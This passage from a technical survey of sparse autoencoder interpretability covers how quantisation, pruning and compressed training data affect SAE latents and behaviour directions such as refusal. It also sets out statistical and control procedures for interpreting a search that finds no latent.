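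Results from larger synthetic tests conflict on how much this helps. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best of five designs, despite explaining less variance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matryoshka came last of four designs on the same benchmark. With 100 active latents, the average best cosine between true and learned features was 0.38 for Matryoshka, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.83 for TopK. *SynthSAEBench* didn't include plain TopK, but it did include BatchTopK, which Matryoshka outperformed there. The papers used different measures of recovery and different sparsity settings. *SynthSAEBench* tested L0 values from 15 to 45, around the data's true value of 34, while *Sanity Checks* used 20 and 100. *SynthSAEBench* also found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because of dead latents.

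To reduce variation between seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This makes a dictionary more reproducible but could make it worse for auditing, because unstable latents tend to be rarer and a latent for a rare behaviour might be left out. An auditor would do better to search the whole pool before discarding anything.

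## What does quantisation do to a sparse autoencoder's readings?

Even a dictionary with a good refusal latent can give a different reading when the model runs at lower precision. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds their values. Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from a full-precision model, with 16 or 32 bits per number, while many deployed models use 8 or 4.

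The effect of quantisation depends on which numbers are rounded. Rounding the model's weights changes nearly every activation the model computes, including those the SAE reads. Rounding activations while the model runs changes the input to each layer directly, even if the weights are exact. Researchers also round the stored activations they use to train an SAE, which doesn't change the model but can produce a different dictionary.

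### How rounding can switch off a latent

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each number with the nearest multiple of a fixed step. For a group of numbers stored in b bits, the step is

s = (largest absolute value in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The divisor is 127 at 8 bits, 31 at 6 bits and 7 at 4 bits, so removing one bit roughly doubles the step. The table shows a group of four numbers being rounded.

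| Precision | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 8 bits | 0.700 | 0.331 | −0.121 | 0.039 |
| 4 bits | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

At 4 bits the step is 0.1, and the last number becomes zero because it is smaller than half a step. One large value can make the rest of its group round to zero. If the first number were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the step would be 1.0 and the other three would become zero.

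Suppose these four numbers are an activation, and a JumpReLU latent has encoder weights (0, 2, 0, 5), no bias and a threshold of 0.8. Its score on the original activation is 2 × 0.33 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.86, so the latent is active. On the 4-bit version its score is 0.60, which is below the threshold, so its reading falls to zero. A linear probe with the same weights would lose only 30% of its reading. In a TopK SAE, a small shift can also switch a latent off by raising another latent's score above its own.

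### Latents in a model with rounded weights

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured how well rounding preserves SAE latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan used openly available SAEs for the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia and layer 12 of Gemma. Duan rounded the weights of each model's attention and MLP blocks to the nearest level and left the SAEs unchanged, then ran the full-precision and rounded versions on the same Wikipedia text from WikiText-2, using 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.

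This gives two series of activation strengths for every latent, one from each version of the model. In Duan's terms a latent survives if the two series have a correlation above 0.9, is degraded if the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged if it is lower. If rounding adds noise that is unrelated to the latent's strength, then

correlation = 1 / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance)

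so a surviving latent can have noise with up to 23% of the variance of its original signal. At a correlation of 0.7, the noise is about as large as the signal.

Duan compared survival with perplexity, the usual measure of how much quantisation degrades a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely tokens.

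| Bits | Gemma latents surviving | Gemma latents damaged | Change in Gemma's perplexity | Pythia latents surviving | Change in Pythia's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

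At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's latents fail the test, but all of these are degraded rather than damaged. Damage becomes common only at 4 bits.

Duan's main claim rests on Gemma at 7 bits, where perplexity improves although 18.7% of latents don't survive. The improvement was between 6.3% and 6.7% in five further samples of the text, so it isn't a sampling accident. Duan suggests that mild rounding may act as a form of regularisation but doesn't establish this.

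Duan's full-precision baseline for Gemma has a perplexity of 458.5 on blocks of 256 tokens and 46.4 with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, report 8.73 for the same model on WikiText-2. They put a beginning-of-text token at the start of every window, which may account for some of the difference. A model that predicts as badly as Duan's probably isn't working normally, so a small improvement in its perplexity is weak evidence about a model that is working normally. The survival figures for Gemma have the same problem, because they come from the pipeline with the higher perplexity.

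Pythia's baseline perplexity of 67.8 is less surprising for such a small model, and its latents decline in much the same way. At 7 bits, its perplexity rises by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of its latents do not survive. This supports the weaker claim that a small change in perplexity can accompany a larger change in the latents.

### Which latents survive

The best single predictor of survival was a latent's highest activation strength at full precision. When Duan sorted Gemma's latents by this peak, 92% of those in the top quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. For Pythia, the figures were 96% and 13%. This may be because, by the formula for correlation, the same amount of noise lowers the correlation less when a latent's strength varies a lot.

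A regression on four full-precision statistics, including a latent's peak strength and how often it is active, predicted survival with an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. With the other statistics held fixed, latents that were active less often survived slightly better, so being active less often doesn't seem to make a latent fragile on its own.

The survival rate depends heavily on the SAE's layer. At 6 bits, 99.95% of latents survived at layer 2 of Pythia, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. This may be because layer 4 has more quantised blocks before it, but the two layers also have different SAEs. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. At layer 4, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise survival to 80.1%, and raising it to 0.95 would lower survival to 44.4%. Comparing the full-precision model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every latent, so the procedure doesn't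 introduce differences.

### Pruning damages the same latents

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Duan zeroed the smallest weights until perplexity roughly matched the 6-bit model's. This meant zeroing 17.5% of the weights in Pythia and about 16% in Gemma. Survival was 61.0% for Pythia, close to its 6-bit figure, and 38.6% for Gemma, lower than its 6-bit figure.

Of the latents that failed under either rounding or pruning, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both. If failures under the two methods had been independent, these shares would have been about 24% and 37%. This suggests that weak latents are vulnerable to many kinds of disturbance, not just rounding.

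Average measures show much less damage from pruning. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, zeroed half of the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B using WANDA, which selects weights by their size and the size of their inputs. They found that SAEs trained on the original models worked almost as well as SAEs trained on the pruned ones. On one measure for Gemma, which compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, the original SAE scored slightly higher, 0.852 against 0.824.

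This doesn't contradict Duan's result. Gupte and colleagues didn't test quantisation, and they measured reconstruction, absorption and similar properties of each SAE on the pruned model. An SAE could score well on all of these even if some of its latents were active on different tokens than before pruning. Duan's correlations measure such changes.

### Rare behaviours and common 4-bit methods

Duan counted only latents active on more than one token in a thousand at full precision, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 latents. A latent for refusing a request could easily be among the other 9,240, because Wikipedia articles contain hardly any requests to a chatbot. The finding about rarity is mildly encouraging for such latents, but it comes only from latents above the cutoff.

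Correlation also ignores changes of scale. If rounding halved a latent's strength on every token, the correlation would stay at 1 and the latent would count as surviving, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed strength would miss many cases. Survival also doesn't establish that a latent affects the model. As Duan notes, earlier work on pruning by Borobia and colleagues found that survival didn't necessarily predict the effect of ablating a latent.

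Plain rounding also does more damage than the methods people usually choose for 4-bit weights. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) describes two of them. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights to limit the expected increase in loss, giving priority to the weights that the loss is sensitive to. AWQ runs the model on sample text and adjusts the step sizes to protect the weights that handle the largest activations. A third method, NF4, concentrates its levels where normally distributed weights would be most common. In *Quantization of Large Models with Weight Outliers and Sparsity* (2026), NF4 uses a separate scale for each block of 64 weights, so a large weight can affect only its own block. Duan used much larger groups, with one step size for all the weights that feed an output.

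Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ weights raised the perplexity of Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B by only 2 to 6%. For Gemma-2-2B, adding 4-bit GPTQ weights to a model that already had 4-bit activations raised perplexity from 9.27 to 9.53, or about 3%. The perplexity of Duan's 4-bit Gemma was 46% higher than the original's. Latents probably survive GPTQ and AWQ better than plain rounding, but Duan's results are a reason not to infer a survival rate from perplexity. Duan didn't test GPTQ, AWQ or NF4, and the nearest measurements for such methods are of behaviour directions rather than latents.

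### Behaviour directions under 4-bit weights

Rounding should affect a difference of means less than it affects a single latent. If rounding adds the same vector to every activation, subtracting one class average from the other cancels that vector, though it can still push latents below their thresholds. Averaging also reduces noise that varies independently between prompts, by a factor of about 11 with 128 prompts in a class.

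*Steering Under Compression* (2026) computed steering directions for the full-precision and quantised versions of several models. The cosine between the original and quantised directions was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 with NF4. Llama had the lowest NF4 values and Gemma the highest. By the bound used earlier for reconstructions, even the best rescaling of an NF4 direction misses 2% to 11% of the original's squared length. The paper scaled every direction to length 1, so these figures don't show whether the gap between the classes shrank.

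*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) did the same for refusal in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 89 prompts of each kind. The cosine with the full-precision direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. As a baseline, the paper computed full-precision directions from separate halves of the prompts, and their cosine was 0.9820.

The 4-bit value is lower than that baseline. Rounding may have changed the direction, or the quantised model's activations may be noisier and give a less exact estimate of an unchanged direction. The baseline also isn't a strict test, because it compares directions from two halves of the prompts, which have separate sampling noise. The full-precision and 4-bit directions come from the same prompts, so much of their noise is shared and cancels. The paper concludes that a proper test would need a model of how quantisation noise affects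 the estimate.

A shift along the refusal direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), 4-bit weights lowered a Qwen2.5 model's projection onto its refusal direction by 0.80 when the researchers forced the start of its reply, and its behaviour also shifted. When the model began its reply freely, the projection fell further, by 1.42, but its behaviour didn't shift. An auditor who sees a lower projection in a quantised model therefore still has to check whether the model refuses less.

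### Rounding activations while the model runs

Activations are harder to round than weights because a few entries are often far larger than the rest. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran Pythia-1.4B with 4-bit GPTQ weights and unrotated 4-bit activations, its perplexity rose from 20.1 to 1,037.7, though they point out that GPTQ isn't designed for 4-bit activations.

A large entry sets the rounding step for the whole activation, and values smaller than half a step become zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu call this range the deadzone. To test whether zeroing these values matters more than the size of the error, they rounded the residual stream at one layer and compared the effect with that of random noise matched to the size of the rounding error in each entry. One task was induction, in which the model must copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. At 3 bits, the models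 kept about 0.1% of their accuracy on this task with rounding and 68% with the noise.

Rounding and the matched noise also affected SAE latents differently. At 8 and 6 bits, rounding caused almost no overall shift in latent activations. At 4 bits, rounding lowered them by 2.3% of their full-precision scale, while the noise raised them by 2.2%. At 2 bits, rounding lowered them by 4.5% and the noise raised them by 2.5%. Rounding small entries to zero removes some of the signal that a latent detects. Noise can raise or lower a latent's score, but its activation can't go below zero, so on average noise increases activations.

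### Keep, zero or restore

Sathyanarayanan and Xu then asked how much of the damage to the model's predictions passes through the affected latents. They compared the quantised activation as it was with two altered versions. One set selected latents to zero, and the other restored their full-precision strengths. With x_q for the quantised activation and z_q for its latent strengths, restoring a set of latents gives

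x_q + sum of (zⱼ − z_qⱼ) dⱼ over the selected latents j

Everything else stays in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error. If the set is empty, the result is exactly x_q, so any change in perplexity comes from the selected latents, not from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The table gives perplexity relative to the quantised model, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Latents changed | Restore the most damaged | Restore random latents | Restore the least damaged | Zero the most damaged |
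|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.940 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 0.737 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.72 |
| 512 | 0.387 | 0.876 | 0.992 | 2.25 |
| 2,048 | 0.150 | 0.547 | 0.959 | 2.64 |

Restoring the 64 most damaged latents lowers perplexity by 26%, while setting them to zero raises it by 72%. Even badly damaged latents therefore carry information that the model uses, so an investigator shouldn't discard them just because quantisation has changed their readings.

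The comparison with random latents is less informative than it looks because the most damaged latents are largely the most active ones, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu acknowledge. Many random latents are probably inactive on a given token, so restoring them changes nothing. Random sets with similar activity would be a better control. The restored values also come from the full-precision model, so the method can locate damage but is not a practical repair for a deployed model.

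Duan found that quantisation preserves strong latents best, while here it damages the strongest latents most. Both can be true, because Duan's correlation measures damage relative to a latent's own variation. An error of 5 can leave the correlation close to 1 for a latent that varies between 0 and 100, but would make a latent that varies between 0 and 5 unrecognisable. Correcting that error would change the activation by the same amount in either case.

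Carrying the reconstruction error through unchanged is a drawback when studying behaviour directions, because the error in x_q also contains rounding damage, which remains whichever latents the researchers restore. If half of a correctness direction lies in the SAE's error, as in the experiment on Qwen3-8B, restoring every latent could leave that half damaged.

### Rotating the activations first

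Many 4-bit methods rotate the activation before rounding it, which spreads large entries over the others, and undo the rotation afterwards. Suppose an activation is (7.0, 0.4). Rounding it directly at 4 bits, with a step of 1.0, gives (7, 0) and loses the second entry. Rotating it by 45° first gives about (5.23, 4.67). Rounding that and rotating back gives about (6.87, 0.53), which keeps both entries with a small error in each.

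Direct 4-bit rounding zeroed 93 to 98% of the values in the input to the last part of each MLP block. These values accounted for 19 to 31% of the input's squared length. With a full rotation before rounding, the zeroed values accounted for only about 0.5%, and the error behaved much more like random noise.

The loss in performance was still larger than the rise in perplexity suggested. In the best-tuned rotated versions of four models, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23%. The models mostly lost rare facts. Each model lost 43 to 51% of the questions that it alone had answered correctly at full precision. Of the questions that all four had answered correctly, three models lost 6 to 9% and the fourth lost 19%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu didn't test refusal or harmful intent, but quantisation could damage any behaviour that seldom affects ordinary text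 while barely changing perplexity.

### Training an SAE on compressed activations

One token of text takes about two bytes to store, but its activation can take several thousand, so researchers who save activations to train an SAE have a reason to compress them. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) tested how this compression affects the SAE's dictionary, mainly using TopK SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 and stored activations from 20 million tokens.

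Yeung first gave compressed activations to an SAE trained on the 32-bit originals. Storing the activations in 16 bits hardly changed the SAE's latents, whose values had an average correlation of 0.99997 with those from the originals. Yeung then trained a new SAE on the compressed activations, with the same random initialisation and token order. Yeung counted an original latent as retained if its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with those of a latent in the new SAE.

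| Change to the training data or seed | Latents retained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One stored value changed by the smallest possible step | 99.98% |
| One value in a million changed by that step | 70.5% |
| All values rounded to 16 bits | 60.6% |
| All values rounded to 4 bits after standardising each entry | 38.0% |
| Different random seed, same data | 23.0% |
| All values rounded to 4 bits directly | 15.6% |

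Training is so sensitive that almost any change leads to a somewhat different dictionary. Changing one value in a million by a minute amount loses 29.5% of the latents, and changing only the seed loses 77%. The 60.6% retained with 16-bit storage therefore doesn't show that 16-bit storage itself destroys two-fifths of the dictionary. Many of the missing latents have shifted rather than disappeared. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the share retained after changing one value in a million from 70.5% to 89.8%.

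Yeung therefore uses the loss from a new seed as the baseline. By that standard, direct rounding to 4 bits does harm. It also lost 24.2% of the latents that normally reappear with a different seed. Ten times as much training raised the agreement between seeds to 42.3% but didn't help direct 4-bit rounding, which stayed at roughly 16%.

The cause is again a few large entries. Standardising subtracts each entry's mean and divides by its standard deviation before rounding, so that no entry dominates the rounding step size. Standardising raised the share of retained latents above the baseline without making the files larger. Direct rounding also fell below the baseline at two layers of Pythia-1.4B.

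Most of these changes would not have shown up in reconstruction error. Moving from 16-bit storage to a 4-bit format that keeps the 16 largest entries in 16 bits raised the FVU only from 0.1355 to 0.1361, but it cut the share of retained latents from 60.6% to 37.6%. That 4-bit format also barely affected the original SAE's latents, 99.9% of which had a correlation above 0.9. Checking the original SAE's latents is the right test for running an existing SAE on stored activations, but it can't predict which latents a new SAE will learn.

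Yeung counted only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which made up about 40% of the dictionary, so the test could again have excluded a latent for a rare behaviour. Linear probes and difference-of-means steering agreed with the SAE results on which formats were acceptable, with three exceptions.

### What to compare at each precision

Latent survival on general text can't show what happens to a particular behaviour. For that, an investigator needs to run the same prompts, some with the behaviour and some without, through both the full-precision and quantised versions of the model. Using the same prompts ensures that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for effects of rounding.

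The behaviour direction can then be recomputed at each precision. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) compares the directions from before and after quantisation using their cosine and the length of the new direction's component along the original. Dividing that length by the original's length gives a retained share, like the one defined earlier for reconstructions. This share reveals a shrinking gap that the cosine misses because it ignores length. Comparing directions computed from separate halves of the prompts shows how much variation to expect from sampling alone.

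The separation d′, measured on the quantised model's activations without an SAE, shows whether the model still distinguishes the two classes. Measuring it along the original direction as well as the recomputed one is useful because a monitor built on the full-precision model would use the original.

At any precision, the gap between the classes also splits into a part in the reconstruction and a part in the SAE's error. The table gives hypothetical gaps along one direction, and the spread within each class is the same throughout.

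| Version of the model | Gap in the activations | Gap in the reconstructions | Gap in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 bits, example A | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 bits, example B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In both examples, the latents give a much weaker signal at 4 bits than at 16 bits. In example A, nearly all of the gap is still present in the activations, but most of it has moved into the SAE's error, so a probe on the activations would still work. In example B, most of the gap is gone from the activations, and the SAE reconstructs about the same share of what remains as it did at 16 bits.

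## When no latent is found, how can one tell why?

If a search for a refusal latent in a 4-bit model finds nothing, rounding may be the cause, but the same search might also have found nothing at 16 bits. Telling these cases apart requires several measurements on the same prompts, because very different causes can produce the same null result.

### Seven explanations for a null result

- **Too little data.** The latent exists, but the sample has too few examples of the behaviour to distinguish it from noise.
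- **Quantisation.** Rounding has weakened the signal in the model or pushed the latent below its threshold.
- **Poor dictionary coverage.** The activations contain the signal, but the SAE leaves it in the reconstruction error.
- **A spread signal.** The latents contain the signal jointly, and no single one has enough of it to stand out.
- **The wrong layer or token.** The model represents the behaviour somewhere else.
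- **No linear representation.** The activations contain the information, but no single direction separates the classes.
- **No representation.** The activations don't contain the information in any form.

Evidence can support the last explanation but never prove it. A failed probe rules out only what that probe could have detected, and a probe at another layer or token, or a different type of classifier, might have succeeded. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on models' explanations of their own behaviour, therefore accepts only the verdict "not established" from a negative result, and applies it only to one intervention, at one site and strength, with one outcome measure.

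*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) examined image-generation models edited to stop them producing a concept. The selected latents separated prompts with the concept from prompts without it with a mean AUROC of 0.75 in the original model, but only 0.55 in the edited one. Yet in a test where the erased concept was cats, adding a direction built from SAE latents recovered much of the concept. The low AUROC meant that the prompts no longer activated those latents, but the rest of the model could still generate cats.

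### Confirming the behaviour and probing the activations

Published work covers most of the checks below, but none of the papers discussed here combines them in this order.

The investigator first confirms that the model shows the behaviour on the test prompts, and counts how often. If the model answers every harmful request in the test set, those requests can't be used to find a refusal latent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tested whether SAE latents affect the prediction of related words, set aside 191 latents as untestable. For 141 of these, the concept never occurred in the test data. The other 50 had at most 24 usable positions, but the test required 30. Counting these latents as failures would have treated a lack of data as evidence that they had no effect.

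The next step is to train a probe on the full-precision activations, without the SAE, and test it on held-out prompts. If the probe separates the classes, the information is present and linearly decodable at that layer and token. If it fails, the investigator should try other layers and tokens, then a nonlinear classifier.

A successful probe may be detecting something other than the behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its wording and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly with 82.4% accuracy, but the best question-only classifier reached 80.0%. Most of the probe's success could therefore come from recognising hard questions. If so, an SAE with no latent for correctness would be missing little.

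The probe's success on one set of prompts also doesn't guarantee that the representation is linear in general. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a property can look linear on the combinations of concepts in the test data but become nonlinear on new ones. The held-out prompts should therefore include some unlike the training prompts, such as refusals on topics the probe hasn't seen.

The investigator then runs the same prompts through the quantised model and repeats the test with both the original probe and a new one. The investigator also needs to check the behaviour again, because the quantised model may no longer refuse some of the prompts.

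### Probing the reconstructions, the errors and the latents

The investigator can now locate the loss within the SAE using the probe tests described earlier, training probes at each precision on the reconstructions x̂, the errors ε, the full set of latents and the best single latent. Using the same SAE throughout ensures that only the activations differ between precisions.

Single latents need a separate test because a good reconstruction doesn't determine how the latents divide up the information. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this with a linear autoencoder that has decoder W. Rotating the latents by a matrix Q gives a new decoder W′ = WQ, and

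W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so every reconstruction stays the same. A probe that reads all the latents loses nothing, but an individual latent can lose a great deal. Suppose one latent has a gap of 2 between the classes, a second has none, and both have independent noise with a spread of 1. The first latent's AUROC is 0.92. After a 45° rotation, each latent has a gap of 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84. Spreading the same signal evenly over 16 latents would leave each with an AUROC of only 0.64.

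A real SAE can't rotate its latents freely, because most rotations would make far more of them active. But the same arithmetic applies to any signal that the dictionary divides among several latents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports an extreme case with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, where SAEs reached near-perfect reconstruction without recovering any of the features.

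If x̂ has lost the signal, the cause could be the dictionary or the encoder. To tell which, the investigator can replace only the encoder with an optimisation over the latent activations, as Engels and colleagues did. If the signal returns, the dictionary can represent it and the encoder's activations were at fault.

### Injecting a known signal

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found something that was there. To check, the investigator can take prompts without the behaviour, split them at random into two groups, and add a known direction u to the activations in one group:

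x′ = x + αu

The whole search then runs on the two groups as if they were examples with and without a behaviour. Repeating it with α at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the spread of the readings along u gives a detection rate for each strength. If the search finds the injected signal in 80% of trials at a strength of 2 but only 20% at a strength of 1, a null result is very weak evidence against a signal of strength 1.

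If u is the decoder direction of an existing latent, the control tests the sample size and the search but not coverage, because that direction is already in the dictionary. A difference of means for some other behaviour also tests coverage. Neither choice shows whether the SAE covers the behaviour that the search missed.

Where the investigator injects u also matters, because quantisation can't affect a direction added after it. If the model rounds its activations, the investigator should add u before the rounding. To test rounded weights, they have to add it at an earlier layer so that the signal passes through those weights.

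The control must also discard the reconstruction error if the question is about coverage. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* tested the same injected direction in two ways while degrading an SAE from an explained variance of 0.78 to 0.47. When the researchers kept the reconstruction error, the recovery score stayed between 0.77 and 0.89. When they passed on only the decoded reconstruction, the score was 0.70 to 0.95 while explained variance was at least 0.66, but fell to 0.36 at an explained variance of 0.47. Keeping the error would therefore have hidden the SAE's decline. The result comes from one concept and one SAE.

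Injected signals are probably easier to find than natural ones, because every example gets the same vector. Varying α between examples makes the control more realistic. A natural positive control, such as a different behaviour with a known latent and a similar number of examples, avoids the problem, but its strength can't be adjusted.

### When the control fails

If a control fails, the measurement can't support a null result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes such a failure in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to test whether refusal lies within a small subspace of moral directions by measuring how much of a direction's length remains after projection onto that subspace. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson left out each moral direction in turn and projected it onto the span of the others. The projections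 were 0.40 to 0.47 of the original length.

That was below 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Known moral directions scored just as low, so a low projection for refusal is not evidence that refusal has nothing to do with morality.

The cause was the token position. The activations just before the model's reply varied along few directions, with an effective dimension of

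PR = (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²) = 14.7

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. Even a random direction in a space of 14.7 dimensions has a typical projection of √(3 / 14.7), or 0.45, onto a three-dimensional subspace. A comparison of the directions' cosines still worked at this position, so only one of the measurements was invalid there.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the problem was the random baseline. One entry of the activation had 59% of the variance, so most random directions with matching covariance pointed largely along it. Their projections reached 0.92 at the 95th percentile, which left almost no room for any direction to stand out. Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is to standardise every entry first. All this evidence comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models.

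### Trying another dictionary

A search of one SAE may find no latent because of the SAE's random starting weights or because of its training text, which mattered in the comparison of web-trained and chat-trained SAEs for refusal. The last step is therefore to repeat the search with other seeds, other widths and, most importantly, an SAE trained on text that contains the behaviour.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* shows that training an SAE with only one random seed can miss a latent that other seeds find. It compares four SAEs that differed only in their seed. One had a latent for noisy detector signals with a held-out AUROC of 0.840, two had weaker versions that failed some of the controls, and one had no candidate.

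A few failures also leave plenty of room for success. If n independent SAEs all lack a latent, the 95% upper bound on the share of such SAEs that have one is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase* reports no successes in 200 training runs, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.5% on the success rate. With no successes in four SAEs, the bound is 53%.

### From pattern to diagnosis

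The table lists the patterns the procedure can produce. A probe "fails" here only if the controls show that it would have detected a signal of the relevant size.

| A probe succeeds on | A probe fails on | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision activations | Quantised activations | Quantisation changed the model |
| Activations at both precisions and full-precision reconstructions | Quantised reconstructions | Quantisation disturbed the SAE's encoding |
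| Activations and reconstruction errors | Reconstructions | Poor dictionary coverage |
| Reconstructions | Every single latent | Signal spread over several latents |
| Activations at another layer or token | Activations at the chosen layer and token | Wrong layer or token |
| Injected controls only | Activations | Consistent with no linear representation at that layer and token |
| Nothing, not even injected controls | Everything | None: the test is too weak |

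Real results will often fit more than one row. Suppose the separation d′ takes these values:

| Precision | Activations | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 bits | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Quantisation lowers the separation in the activations by 0.6, and reconstruction at 16 bits lowers it by 1.0. If the two losses added up, the 4-bit reconstructions would have a separation of 1.4. They have 0.8, which suggests that quantisation also disturbed the encoding and lowered the separation by another 0.6. So three of the explanations apply, and replacing the SAE alone would recover only part of the loss. Restoring the 16-bit strengths of a few latents at a time, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu did, could identify which latents cause the extra loss.

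AUROC is less suitable for this calculation because, as shown earlier, it barely changes when the classes are already far apart.

In another mixed pattern, a linear probe fails on the activations but succeeds on the reconstructions. This can happen when the activations contain the information but not along a single direction, as in the earlier example with fraud and violence. If a probe succeeds on both x̂ and ε, the retained share measures how much of the gap the reconstruction keeps.

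### How large an effect could the search have found?

For a comparison of two averages, with n examples per class, the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect is approximately

d = (z_α + z_power) × √(2 / n)

d measures separation in the same way as d′, z_α is the cutoff for significance, and z_power is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. With 50 examples per class and a single two-sided test at the 5% level, d is (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 = 0.56.

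A search through a dictionary runs thousands of tests, and at the 5% level about 800 of 16,384 irrelevant latents would pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to about 4.67.

| Latents tested | Smallest detectable d with 50 per class | Equivalent AUROC | Examples per class needed for d = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 50 |
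| 10 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 85 |
| 16,384 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 194 |

With 50 examples per class, a latent with an AUROC of 0.70 would probably fail the corrected test, and the null result would then reflect the small sample.

Sparse latents are even harder to detect. A latent like those in the splitting example, active on 5% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones, would be active on two or three prompts in a sample of 50 harmful ones. Its d is about 0.32 if it is equally strong whenever it is active.

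One way to gain power is to choose ten candidates on one set of prompts and test only those on another, which lowers the smallest detectable effect to 0.73. Another is to use a less strict correction. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits the expected share of false discoveries among the latents that pass, rather than the chance of any false discovery. It uses "knockoffs", synthetic copies that imitate the latents' correlations but have no connection of their own to the behaviour. To pass, a latent must be more strongly related to the behaviour than its copy is. Only about 25% of the highly active latents in the layer examined passed as relevant to the task.

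### Equivalence bounds

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is zero, or even small. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says that researchers who want to claim an effect is negligible must first decide what range of effects is too small to matter, and should do so before seeing the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects beyond that range in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the entire 90% confidence interval has to lie within the range.

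*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) turns this around and reports the narrowest band that the data support. For an AUROC at or above 0.5, the band extends from 0.5 by

(AUROC − 0.5) + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.52. With 50 examples per class, the standard error is about 0.058 and a band of two standard errors extends about 0.115 from chance, so the true AUROC could plausibly be 0.61. With 1,000 examples per class, the standard error is 0.013 and the band extends only 0.026. The same estimate is then much better evidence that there is no useful signal.

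A power calculation should count only independent examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that any selectivity in one of its tests is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, which it calls a "bounded absence". The test could detect an effect of 0.335 standard deviations if all 195 items are counted, but those items came from only 75 prompts. If the items from each prompt were completely redundant, the detectable effect would be 0.335 × √(195/75), or 0.54, which is above the 0.4 bound. The paper acknowledges that the bound is no longer comfortable when it counts prompts instead of items.

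Putting an upper bound on the AUROC of every latent in a dictionary takes far more data than doing so for one probe. If 16,384 latents all had true AUROCs of 0.5 and their estimates varied independently, the best of them would still score about 0.73 on 50 examples per class, with an upper confidence limit a little above 0.8. So a sample of that size can't rule out a latent with an AUROC of 0.8, even when no latent has any signal.

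### A neutrino model with no latent for the shape of an event

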